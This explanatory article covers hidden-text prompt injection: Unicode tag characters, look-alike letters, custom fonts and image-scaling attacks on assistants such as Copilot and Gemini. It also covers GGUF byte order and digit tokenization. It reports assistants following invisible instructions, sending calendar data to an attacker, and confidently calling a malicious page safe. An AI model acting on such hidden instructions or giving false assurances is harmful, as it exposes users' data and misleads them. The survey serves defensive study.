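Whether a character is invisible depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting code points in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found that 130 had no visible effect in any of them. In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* offered readers a file with the blog's name in tag letters between two square brackets. Some readers saw empty brackets, but others saw the hidden name as a row of accented letters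 and symbols because their browsers had misread the UTF-8 as a Western European encoding.

### Why a model can still read them

Byte-level and byte-fallback tokenizers can encode characters that no font displays by spelling them out in bytes. If a tokenizer instead replaced every unfamiliar character with the same "unknown" token, a message in tag letters would become a row of identical tokens that the model couldn't read.

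In the Welsh flag emoji, all the tag letters begin with the bytes F3 A0 81, and only the last byte changes. UTF-8 uses that byte to store the lowest six bits of the code point, which are the same in a tag letter and its ASCII original. The last byte is always the ASCII value plus 40 in hexadecimal, so "g" changes from 67 to A7. A tokenizer may merge some of these bytes, but different letters still produce different token sequences. To the model, the hidden text is therefore a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter always has the same replacement.

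A model still has to learn which ASCII character each tag character stands for. Embrace The Red suspected that training data had contained tag characters, which seems plausible because some flag emoji contain them, but AI companies rarely publish the data that could confirm it. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, write that current chatbots tokenize each tag character as the corresponding ASCII byte. That can't be literally true unless other software converts the text first, because none of the four UTF-8 bytes of a tag "g" is 0x67, the ASCII byte for "g".

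### Letters that only look the same

Some letters from different alphabets look the same to a person but are encoded differently, which can change how a word is tokenized. The Latin "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) look identical in most fonts. The word "bank" is 62 61 6E 6B in UTF-8, but with the Cyrillic letter it becomes 62 D0 B0 6E 6B. A tokenizer that has a single token for "bank" must then build the altered word from other tokens. Even NFKC normalisation leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it belongs to a different alphabet.

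A person and a model usually still read the same words when letters are replaced with look-alikes, so this is a poor way to hide an instruction. It is more useful against a filter that searches for an exact word. The replacement also changes the tokens, which can weaken an attack. Chang and colleagues rewrote forged chat templates in look-alike letters and found them much less effective on Qwen3.

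Aiersilan and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Boucher and colleagues with grouping look-alike characters, invisible characters, reordering and deletions as one family of attacks. Reordering uses control characters meant for right-to-left scripts. These characters can make a reviewer see a different line of code from the one the computer runs.

### How often models follow hidden instructions

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models 30 trivia questions that each contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Some instructions used tag characters, with one for each letter. Others used zero-width characters, with a pattern of eight for each letter. A reply counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer without the correct one. The models answered with and without a tool for running Python code:

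| Model | Compliance without the tool | Compliance with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps because it lets the model write a short program to decode the characters. A ranking elsewhere in the paper gives lower figures for models with the tool, but these look like averages over both conditions.

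The rates in the table overstate the danger from a poisoned web page. In three of the four test conditions, the system prompt mentioned a hidden instruction in the text, and in two of those three it also explained how to decode it. When the system prompt gave no hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. With full decoding rules and the tool, compliance reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. Someone who controls only a web page or an email can't normally add decoding rules to the system prompt, though Graves points out that an attacker might be able to in a multi-agent system, by controlling a tool's description.

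The models also differed in which characters they could decode. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every benign instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain this, but didn't examine either. Tokenizers could matter even when a program does the decoding, because the model may first have to copy the invisible characters into the program.

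The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, perhaps because these models were trained to resist it. But it raised compliance from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4.

Aiersilan and colleagues gave the models no hints and found much higher compliance in some newer products. They designed a trap for students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer unread. Invisible tag characters in the assignment spell out an instruction to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed code word to the reply. In 2026, the organisers of the AI conference ICML announced a similar trap for reviewers who let a chatbot write their reviews.

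By 31 July 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues had tested 13 configurations from eight model families, with 12 attempts each. Six configurations never produced the code word, either because software removed the characters or because the model didn't act on them. The large commercial chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, complied most reliably. However, the published ratings combine these tests with companies' announcements and other people's security reports, so they aren't purely measurements.

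The two studies used different kinds of hidden instruction. Graves's contradicted the visible question, and a reply that gave both answers didn't count as compliance. Aiersilan and colleagues hid a request to add a line to an essay, which a model can follow while still writing the essay. They also tested newer models, and used the companies' own chat interfaces for the closed ones, whereas Graves connected to the models directly. A model that rarely complied in Graves's test may therefore still be able to read tag characters, and one that often complied in the classroom test might not obey a harmful command.

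### From a pasted message to a calendar invitation

Riley Goodside gave the first well-known demonstration in January 2024 by pasting ordinary-looking text with invisible instructions into ChatGPT, which then created an image with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Within days, Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published a tool for revealing invisible text. He also showed that a model can produce such text as well as read it, and warned that a person who approves or forwards a message may pass on instructions they can't see.

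Later in 2024, Rehberger turned the technique into an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's files and email. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*, the attack required Copilot to read an email or attachment, have access to other programs, and process the invisible characters. The attack could then send sensitive data to an outsider through a link. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August, according to a news report that Language Log cites.

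BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* describes a 2025 test of six assistants by Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek processed the hidden text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude did not. Gemini was the most worrying because it can read a user's email and calendar.

In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher vict0ni describes testing a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Because of hidden text, Gemini told the user that the title was "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the meeting's description, link and organiser's name, and Gemini read it even if the user had not accepted the invitation. These tests changed what Gemini told the user. BeyondMachines adds that a hidden command in an email could make Gemini search the inbox for sensitive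 information, but the calendar tests didn't demonstrate that.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) also concluded that Google did not plan to patch the flaw.

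Such results can go out of date quickly. Claude did not process tag characters in FireTail's test, but was among the chatbots that followed them most reliably in tests Aiersilan and colleagues completed in July 2026. A company may filter one product and not another, or change its filter between versions. In January, FireTail (2026) tried text hidden in an emoji. The hidden text still affected Gemini, and affected Grok on a second attempt, but did not affect DeepSeek, Meta's assistant, ChatGPT or Claude.

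### Split words in phishing emails

Microsoft came across tag characters in ordinary phishing while looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants. Its researchers had written a rule that flagged emails with characters from the tag block. The first version also flagged the English, Scottish and Welsh flags, so they excluded those. Most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as test messages from security researchers, until the number rose more than sixtyfold in a day:

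| Date in 2026 | Emails that matched the rule |
|---|---|
| 8 February | about 21,000 |
| 9 February | over 1.3 million |
| 11 February | over 2.3 million |
| 26 February | about 2.37 million |
| Late March | roughly 80% fewer on each weekday |
| After 15 May | a low level with occasional small spikes |

Microsoft gives both 11 and 26 February as the peak, a discrepancy that The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* points out. Both dates may be correct because they come from different measurements. The earlier is the highest point in a chart of all matches in the weeks around the campaign's start, and the later is the peak for the campaign's own senders over several months. The Next Web's figure of 2.37 million messages "a weekday" is the maximum, since weekday totals in the early phase started at about one million.

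About 96% of the flagged volume came from sender domains with financial names, including 148 domains on 9 February alone. The senders sent almost nothing at weekends. The names of the 20 busiest domains were combinations of just 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service whose good reputation could make the messages look more trustworthy.

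In a sample of the emails, the senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" and included no instructions for AI. A person still saw the whole word, but a filter that searched for those seven letters in a row would not find it. Phishers had broken up keywords with other invisible characters years earlier, as Microsoft (2021) described. Only the choice of tag characters and the scale were new.

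A filter that compares exact strings can miss a word that readers recognise. Microsoft's data doesn't show how often this happened. Other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. ActiveCampaign said that its moderation system gave the same result for messages with and without invisible characters.

Microsoft doesn't report how many messages reached an inbox or how many people replied, so its data can't confirm The Next Web's conclusion that the campaign failed, though that may be right. On the busiest day, the remaining share of just under 1% could still have been more than 20,000 emails, though the rule for tag characters may have caught some of them. The report also doesn't compare delivery rates with and without the invisible characters, so we can't tell whether they helped the senders. The wider campaign began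 before the senders started using these characters and continued after they stopped.

The campaign also provides little evidence about language models. No email in the sample tried to instruct an assistant, so the data can't show how often models follow instructions in hidden text. Microsoft suggests that splitting a word like "funding" with an invisible character might mislead a token-based classifier, because the word would no longer produce its usual tokens, but it didn't measure this. The same character also gave defenders a clear signal, since ordinary emails rarely contain it.

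### Fonts that change what a reader sees

A custom font can create a mismatch without any unusual characters. A font is a file that links each character to a drawn shape, and a website can supply its own. If the font draws "a" as "m", a person sees "m", but a program that reads the page's code receives "a".

Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built a test page on this principle. Its code was mostly harmless fan fiction about a video game, with a short passage of apparent gibberish. In a browser, the font turned the gibberish into readable instructions that would have given an attacker control of the user's computer, while the fan fiction was too small and faint to notice. This reverses the calendar attack, because the person sees the dangerous text and the assistant sees the harmless text.

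In December 2025, Paz asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. None found the hidden instructions, and all said the page posed no security concern. Paz tested only assistants that read a page's code without displaying it. An assistant that worked from a screenshot would see the same shapes as the user, although software can also change an image before the model receives it, for instance by resizing it. The test used a single page, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on real users.

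### Who is responsible?

LayerX reported the font problem to the companies on 16 December 2025. Microsoft opened a case the next day and was the only company to later fix the problem completely. Anthropic closed the report on the day it arrived because its policy excludes social engineering and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Google first gave the report high priority, then downgraded and closed it. Paz suspects that a fix would have taken too much effort. Google said the flaw couldn't cause users serious harm, according to Хакер's *Рендеринг шрифтов заставляет ИИ-помощников одобрять вредоносные команды* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine.

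Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful, and the font attack fits that definition well because the user can read the dangerous command and has to choose to run it. The browser also works as designed, so there is no conventional software bug to fix. Google's argument about Gemini has some merit too, since removing invisible characters wouldn't stop an attacker from putting false details in the visible part of an invitation.

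Paz objects that people ask an assistant about a page because they are suspicious, and that a false assurance gives the attacker the benefit of the assistant's reputation. Even without analysing fonts, the companies could reduce this harm by having an assistant that has read only a page's code tell the user that it doesn't know how the page looks. All 11 assistants expressed confidence instead.

The case for holding a vendor responsible is stronger when the characters are invisible. The Gemini user could see nothing suspicious in the calendar, and got the false details from an assistant that Google had connected to it. Stripping the tag characters would have removed those details. Other companies' assistants resisted the same test, which suggests that protection was practical, although a filter has to keep the three flag emoji that use tag characters.

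AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* treats defence against tag characters as the job of AI application developers. BGR quotes Amazon's engineers as calling protective measures "fundamental components" of critical applications. Leaving the defence to developers makes sense when one company supplies a model and another builds a product with it, but Google supplies both Gemini and Google Calendar. Customers can do little except disconnect the two. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, advised organisations to turn off Gemini's automatic access to employees' email and calendars until Google fixed the problem.

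## When do the same bytes become different numbers?

A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file as bytes. A program that reads those bytes in the wrong order gets different weights and in effect runs a different model. Numbers in a prompt have a milder version of this problem, because tokenizers group their digits in different ways.

### Byte order in model files

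llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models on ordinary computers, keeps each model in a GGUF file. The file starts with a short header, continues with metadata such as the number of layers, and ends with the weights. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, describes the format as unambiguous because the file holds everything a program needs to load the model. Byte order is an exception. Files are little-endian by default but can also be big-endian, and the specification admits that there is "no way to determine if a model is big-endian". Without other information, a program should assume little-endian.

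The default suits PCs and phones, which nearly all have little-endian processors. IBM's s390x mainframes are big-endian, so their users need converted files. VyoJ's collection *Big-Endian SLMs*, for example, offers small Llama and Qwen models for an IBM mainframe operating system. According to llama.cpp's guide for mainframes, the names of big-endian files usually have the suffix "-be", but the specification's naming rules have no field for byte order.

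### A mainframe reads the header backwards

GitHub user chenqiny (September 2023) reported in *Failed to execute any models on s390x* that llama.cpp rejected every model on a mainframe with the message "invalid magic number 47475546". A magic number is a fixed value at the start of a file that identifies the file's format. In GGUF, it is the letters GGUF, or the bytes 47 47 55 46. llama.cpp read the four bytes as a single integer and compared it with the value a little-endian machine would get.

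Other header fields change even more. The table shows three fields of a little-endian file, including the number of weight arrays in chenqiny's model:

| Field | Bytes in the file | Little-endian reading | Big-endian reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 47 47 55 46 | 0x46554747 | 0x47475546 |
| Format version | 03 00 00 00 | 3 | 50,331,648 |
| Number of weight arrays | 23 01 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 291 | about 2.5 × 10^18 |

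chenqiny then changed the conversion script so that it wrote the header and metadata in big-endian order. llama.cpp now loaded the model and correctly reported 32 layers and a vocabulary of 125,696 tokens. But the model answered every prompt by repeating the same HTML tag, because its weights were still wrong. Adding a step to reverse the weights had no effect at first, because chenqiny's conversion script never called the function that contained it.

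### One weight read both ways

To find the fault, chenqiny printed the same weights from the memory of a PC and of the mainframe. The first was 3D8D0000 on the PC and 8D3D0000 on the mainframe. Both are floating-point numbers of 32 bits, which consist of a sign bit s, eight bits for an exponent e and 23 bits for a fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

| Part | PC: 3D8D0000 | Mainframe: 8D3D0000 |
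|---|---|---|
| Sign s | 0 | 1 |
| Exponent e | 01111011 = 123 | 00011010 = 26 |
| Fraction f | 0001101 and 16 zeros = 13/128 | 0111101 and 16 zeros = 61/128 |
| Value | 1.1016 × 2^−4 ≈ 0.0688 | −1.4766 × 2^−101 ≈ −5.8 × 10^−31 |

The weight has changed sign and is now practically zero. The damage to other weights in chenqiny's printout varies widely:

| Weight | On the PC | Value | On the mainframe | Value |
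|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3DE70000 | 0.1128 | E73D0000 | −8.9 × 10^23 |
| Fifth | 3D3B0000 | 0.0457 | 3B3D0000 | 0.0029 |
| Thirteenth | 3D3D0000 | 0.0461 | 3D3D0000 | 0.0461 |

The thirteenth weight survives because its first two bytes are equal, and the fifth still looks plausible. The third weight is so large that multiplying two such numbers exceeds the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10^38. This probably explains why a version of llama.cpp with extra checks stopped at a "not a number" value. The ordinary version skips those checks for speed, so it kept running and produced nonsense.

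On the mainframe, only the first two bytes of 3D8D0000 changed places, whereas reversing all four would have given 00008D3D. This is probably because the weights were originally in BF16, a two-byte format that keeps only the first half of a four-byte number. chenqiny converted the model on the mainframe, where the script could have read each pair of bytes in the wrong order and then added the zeros. A later change to llama.cpp's conversion software, *convert : fix big-endian conversion*, addresses this kind of error. On s390x, the script now assumes that the original weights are little-endian and reverses each weight's bytes as it reads them.

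### Detecting a mismatched file

llama.cpp's developers responded to chenqiny's report with *gguf : support big endian platform*. This change raised the format from version 2 to version 3 and added an option for writing big-endian files. It also made llama.cpp compare the magic number letter by letter, so that "GGUF" looks the same on every machine.

The comparison had previously caught files with mismatched byte order by accident, but it no longer did after the change. The description of the change mentions a check for this, but the final code has none. A mismatched file could still fail at a later field, such as an impossible number of weight arrays, but the error might not show the cause.

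In June 2025, Teo (2025) added an explicit check for mismatched byte order to *ggml*, the library on which llama.cpp runs. The check uses the format version, which is a small number. Version 3 becomes 0x03000000 when its bytes are read in the wrong order, so llama.cpp now rejects any file whose version has zeros as its last four hexadecimal digits. The error message suggests a possible byte-order mismatch. Teo's comment in the code gives the misread version as 0x30000000, which reverses the hexadecimal digits instead of the bytes, but the check still works because the last four digits of both numbers are zeros.

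So a program can infer the byte order from the version, even though no field records it. Some programs reject a file in the unexpected order, while gguf-rs' *GGUF File Parser*, an independent library, supports both. The same file may therefore open in one program and not in another, but neither program loads wrong weights.

### Why conversion needed so many repairs

To convert a file to the other byte order, software has to know where each number begins and ends. KerfuffleV2, a developer who helped chenqiny in 2023, pointed out that llama.cpp's compressed formats mix single bytes with two-byte numbers. Reversing the bytes in fixed-size groups would scramble the data, so a converter needs separate rules for each format.

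The *gguf* Python package in llama.cpp, which handles model files, had a variable for byte order but didn't use it until February 2025. Aleksei Nikiforov's change that month made it possible to convert a model between byte orders in either direction on an ordinary PC. Debian's *gguf-convert-endian* (2025) documents a command-line tool for this conversion.

BF16 needed a further change in October because the conversion script treated its data as single bytes by default, according to llama.cpp's record of the change. Reversing a single byte does nothing, so the script first has to group the bytes in pairs. MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits, has no byte order to change because it packs two weights into a byte and uses one more byte for a scale that a group of weights shares. In November, AlekseiNikiforovIBM (2025) therefore made *gguf_convert_endian.py* skip MXFP4 data.

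The same package also handled byte order inconsistently. Its code for reading files left the weights in the file's byte order, but its code for writing files treated them as if they were in the computer's order. A tool that edited only the metadata could therefore reverse the bytes of the weights when it should have copied them unchanged. *gguf-py : fix passing non-native endian tensors* solved this by skipping the reversal for such tools. Even so, according to llama.cpp's guide, the converter may not support every data type and may fail on some models.

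### How tokenizers group digits

Written numbers always put the most significant digit first, so a reader doesn't have to guess their order. But many tokenizers combine up to three digits into one token, and they can start counting from either end:

| Grouping | 1234567 | + 89012 | = 1323579 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 890 · 12 | 132 · 357 · 9 |
| From the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 · 012 | 1 · 323 · 579 |

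With grouping from the right, the model can add the tokens in matching positions: 567 + 012 = 579, 234 + 89 = 323, and the 1 stays the same. With grouping from the left, the tokens don't line up, because the last token has one digit in the first number but two in the second. A token's value also depends on the number's length. The token "123" stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but 12,300,000 in 12345678.

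Singh and Strouse (2024), among others, found that tokenization affects arithmetic. Misaligned digit groups may also explain why Llama 3.1 answered nearly twice as many long sums correctly when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right.

Other tokenizers avoid the question by giving every digit its own token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, place Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 in this group, while Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 use tokens of several digits. These are all older models, and the gap Zheng and colleagues measured may differ in newer ones. A model that writes out its working or runs a program doesn't have to produce a long sum in one go, which could hide the weakness without removing it.

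The gap is hard to track from published comparisons. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mentioned how the models tokenized numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use longer ones but didn't mention the difference. A model that scores worse in such a comparison may be worse at arithmetic, or its tokenizer may have made the task harder.

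The order of the digits also matters. In 347 + 253 = 600, the first digit of the answer is 6 only because of a carry that starts in the last column. A model that writes the answer from left to right must work out that carry before writing anything. If the sum is written backwards, as 743 + 352 = 006, the model can work out each digit from its own column and the carry from the previous one.

Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit sums, with the digits in either the usual or reversed order. In models with single-digit tokens, they tried to read the second digit of the answer from the model's internal values before the model had written the first. This worked 29% of the time with the usual order and 11% of the time with reversed digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The usual order thus seems to force a model to compute part of the answer in advance.

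### Could an attacker use byte order?

None of the cases above was an attack. They were compatibility failures, where a mainframe could not run a model, and accuracy failures, where a model made arithmetic errors. A model with byte-reversed weights also tends to fail visibly, which makes reversal a poor way to hide an attack.

The bytes FF FF FF FF mean 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned integer but −1 as a signed one. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a security flaw in llama.cpp's tokenizer caused by confusing the two types in a size comparison. Crafted text could make the tokenizer write beyond the memory reserved for its output. The record lists a severity of 8.6 out of 10, and version b5721 fixed the flaw.

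The numbers in a model file can also cause trouble. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the code that loads GGUF files, with a severity of 8.9. An integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space reserved for it and wraps around to a much smaller number. Here, it could make the program read and write outside the correct area of memory. In both flaws, a misread number put the whole computer at risk, though neither involved byte order.

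An attacker could exploit byte order if a language model and a payment program read the same bytes in different orders. Suppose that a company receives payment requests as binary records, and a language model reviews each one as hexadecimal digits. The model has to reject any amount above 1,000. An outsider sends a request with the amount 00 00 01 F4. The model assumes big-endian order and approves a payment of 500, but the payment program uses little-endian order and reads the amount as 4,093,706,240.

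This case would be exploitable because the outsider supplies the bytes, the model and the payment program read them as different numbers, and money depends on the result. But it requires an unusually careless design, in which the model isn't given the byte order and the payment program has no limit of its own. Ordinary software can prevent the mismatch by decoding the amount once and giving both the same decimal number.

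Byte order is less useful to an attacker in model files, because anyone who can supply the file already controls its weights and gains little from reversing their bytes. It would matter mainly if a security scanner read the file in one byte order and the loading program used the other. The scanner would then probably read an absurd version number or array count and stop with an error. The attack could succeed only if the company treated a failed scan as a pass.

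## Do images and audio have the same weakness?

Images and audio also reach a model as numbers, and the software that prepares them can vary in more ways than a text decoder can. It may rotate an image, drop its transparency, shrink it and cut it into pieces, while the user sees the original. Researchers have used this difference to give assistants in everyday use instructions that people can't see. For audio, most of the evidence concerns lost accuracy.

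### From an image file to model input

| Step | What the software does | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | calculates pixels from the compressed file | two decoding libraries |
| Orientation | turns the picture as the camera's data indicates | a photo viewer and the model's image loader |
| Transparency | blends see-through pixels with a background, or ignores the transparency | a photo viewer and the image loader |
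| Colour conversion | converts other colour formats to red, green and blue | the training software and the device that runs the model |
| Resizing | calculates a smaller picture | a person who sees the original and the model, or two resizing libraries |
| Cutting | divides the picture into patches, tiles or learned tokens | two programs that run the same model |

JPEG, the usual format for photos, doesn't store pixels directly, so a decoder has to calculate them. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that three common libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, get slightly different pixels from the same file because some use a faster, less exact calculation. Accuracy usually fell when a model ran with a different decoder from the one used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) adds colour conversion as a source of mismatch, since many hardware decoders don't produce the red, green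 and blue values that most models expect. Speed still gives developers a reason to switch decoders, and *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) compares three ways to prepare the same image files to find the fastest.

Phones often store a photo sideways and record the correct orientation in separate data called EXIF. Photo viewers apply this data, but some image loaders ignore it. In the pilot experiments of *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026), the loader gave the wrong orientation for 28 of 100 pictures, and the researchers had to process those again. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) measured the effect on a network that estimates how cloudy water is. One phone stored its photos at a different angle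 from the training photos, and rotating them to match lowered the average error by about 7%.

In the last step, software cuts the picture into small squares called patches, and an encoder turns them into vectors, called visual tokens, for the language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, pads each picture to a square, resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels and produces 576 visual tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). InternVL3.5 uses 448 × 448 pixels and 256 tokens, but can split a large picture into tiles. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) allows up to 12 tiles plus a small copy of the whole picture, which makes at most 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens. A program with a lower limit would give the same model less detail.

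### A row of pixels that changes when it shrinks

Suppose software reduces a row of nine pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), to three pixels. The nearest-neighbour method keeps the middle pixel of each group of three and ignores the other two, while averaging uses all three.

| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Full size | 240 · 0 · 240 · 240 · 0 · 240 · 240 · 240 · 240 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 · 0 · 240 |
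| Average | 160 · 160 · 240 |

At full size, the row is nearly white with two thin dark lines. Shrinking it with nearest neighbour turns two-thirds of it solid black, while averaging turns the same part grey. Shrinking an image further increases the difference. If software shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height, nearest neighbour uses only one pixel in 64, so those pixels can form a completely different picture without changing much of the original.

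Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic, combine several neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. Libraries also implement these methods differently, so a picture made for one library may not work on another.

### Scaling attacks on real services

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack. They found that the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were all vulnerable. They then hid a picture of a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services:

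| Service | Input size they inferred | Result | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | over 60% tagged "sheep" with confidence above 0.9 | acknowledged the problem and discussed solutions |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | "sheep" or "goat" ranked highest for all | confirmed it and began a fix |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | "sheep" or "goat" ranked highest for all | confirmed it and began a fix |
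| Tencent | 224 × 224 | "sheep" or "goat" ranked highest for all | confirmed it and began a fix |

Web browsers also resize pictures, and Xiao and colleagues showed that this can reveal a hidden picture. They suggested that two people could open the same scanned contract and see different terms.

A wrong label became a more serious problem once models could follow written instructions and use tools. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture that revealed an instruction when it was shrunk. Gemini then used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool showed no preview of the smaller picture, and its Zapier configuration approved every action without asking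 the user.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture while the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates or replies from the companies. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash of 84.5% for an attack that adapted to the model's answers and 32.1% for fixed pictures.

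Keeping the resizing settings secret offers limited protection. Xiao and colleagues worked out the settings of all four services from their answers. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues recovered similar details for newer models, including versions of GPT and Claude. They showed the models grids of different sizes and worked out the patch size from the drop in accuracy when a grid lined up with the hidden patches.

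### How far does a picture have to shrink?

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested 300 pictures with hidden text on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted a success only if the model reported the text in a reduced copy but not in the 512 × 512 original:

| Size of the reduced copy | Reduction in width | Average success | Individual models |
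|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

Zhao and colleagues did the shrinking themselves, so the results don't show that these companies' software would shrink pictures as much. LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 × 336, where the attack almost always failed. A much larger original could shrink eightfold and still end at that size, but they didn't test this. Their criterion also doesn't measure whether a person would notice the text in the original.

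The pictures had little effect on what web agents did. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but acted on it in only 4.00%. GPT-4o reported it in 30.33% and acted on it in 3.67%. With pictures made with a simpler method, the two agents acted on the instruction in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, or five and six fewer cases out of 300. Trail of Bits achieved a full data theft, but it tailored its pictures to the target's resizing method and chose a configuration that approved every tool call.

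In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL, blurring, recompression and similar filters barely helped, with 67% to 69% of attacks succeeding with them and 68% without. Their detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model finds in the original picture with the text it finds in nine reduced copies, so each picture needs ten readings. In its first test, ScaleGuard lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures, though that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of about 4%. Against new pictures designed to evade it, it lowered the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

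### Different pictures can become identical

Shrinking can also hide a visible detail from a model. In the nine-pixel example, averaging turns both 240 · 0 · 240 and 160 · 160 · 160 into 160, so the model receives the same value whether or not the original had a dark line.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, found patterns that disappear in the same way under more complex methods. When Pillow halves a picture with its bicubic method, it calculates each new pixel in a row from eight old ones, with these weights:

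(−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3) / 256

If all eight pixels are 128, the new pixel is also 128. Changing the middle four by +20, −60, +60 and −20 produces visible stripes with the values 148, 68, 188 and 108. But the new pixel changes by

(29 × 20 − 111 × 60 + 111 × 60 − 29 × 20) / 256 = 0

The changes also cancel in the neighbouring new pixels. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such patterns to make pairs of pictures with different correct answers, such as one with two marks and the other with three. All 45 pairs they made for three open models reached the model as identical data, while none of 147 control attempts did.

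A model can't do better than chance on such a pair, however long it reasons or often it looks at the picture again. But the method is limited, because ordinary pictures rarely have the right size. It worked in 17 of the 20 bicubic configurations they checked, and all 17 shrank the picture by a whole-number factor. Even after resizing 200 benchmark pictures to suit the method, they obtained only eight pairs with clearly legible marks.

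The finding also shows a limit of defences against hidden text. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) present a defence that they say prevents every variant of the scaling attack. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that such defences stop an attacker's content from appearing in the smaller picture, but that the loss of details from the picture is a different problem.

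### Transparency

Image formats such as PNG can store an extra number for each pixel, called alpha, which runs from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). A viewer uses it to blend the stored colour with a background:

displayed value = alpha × stored value + (1 − alpha) × background

The result depends on the viewer. The table uses the background colours listed by Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

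| Reader | Background | Black pixel (0), alpha 0.5 | Grey pixel (0.5), alpha 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Preview on a Mac | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Photos on Windows 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Software that discards alpha | none | 0.00 | 0.50 |

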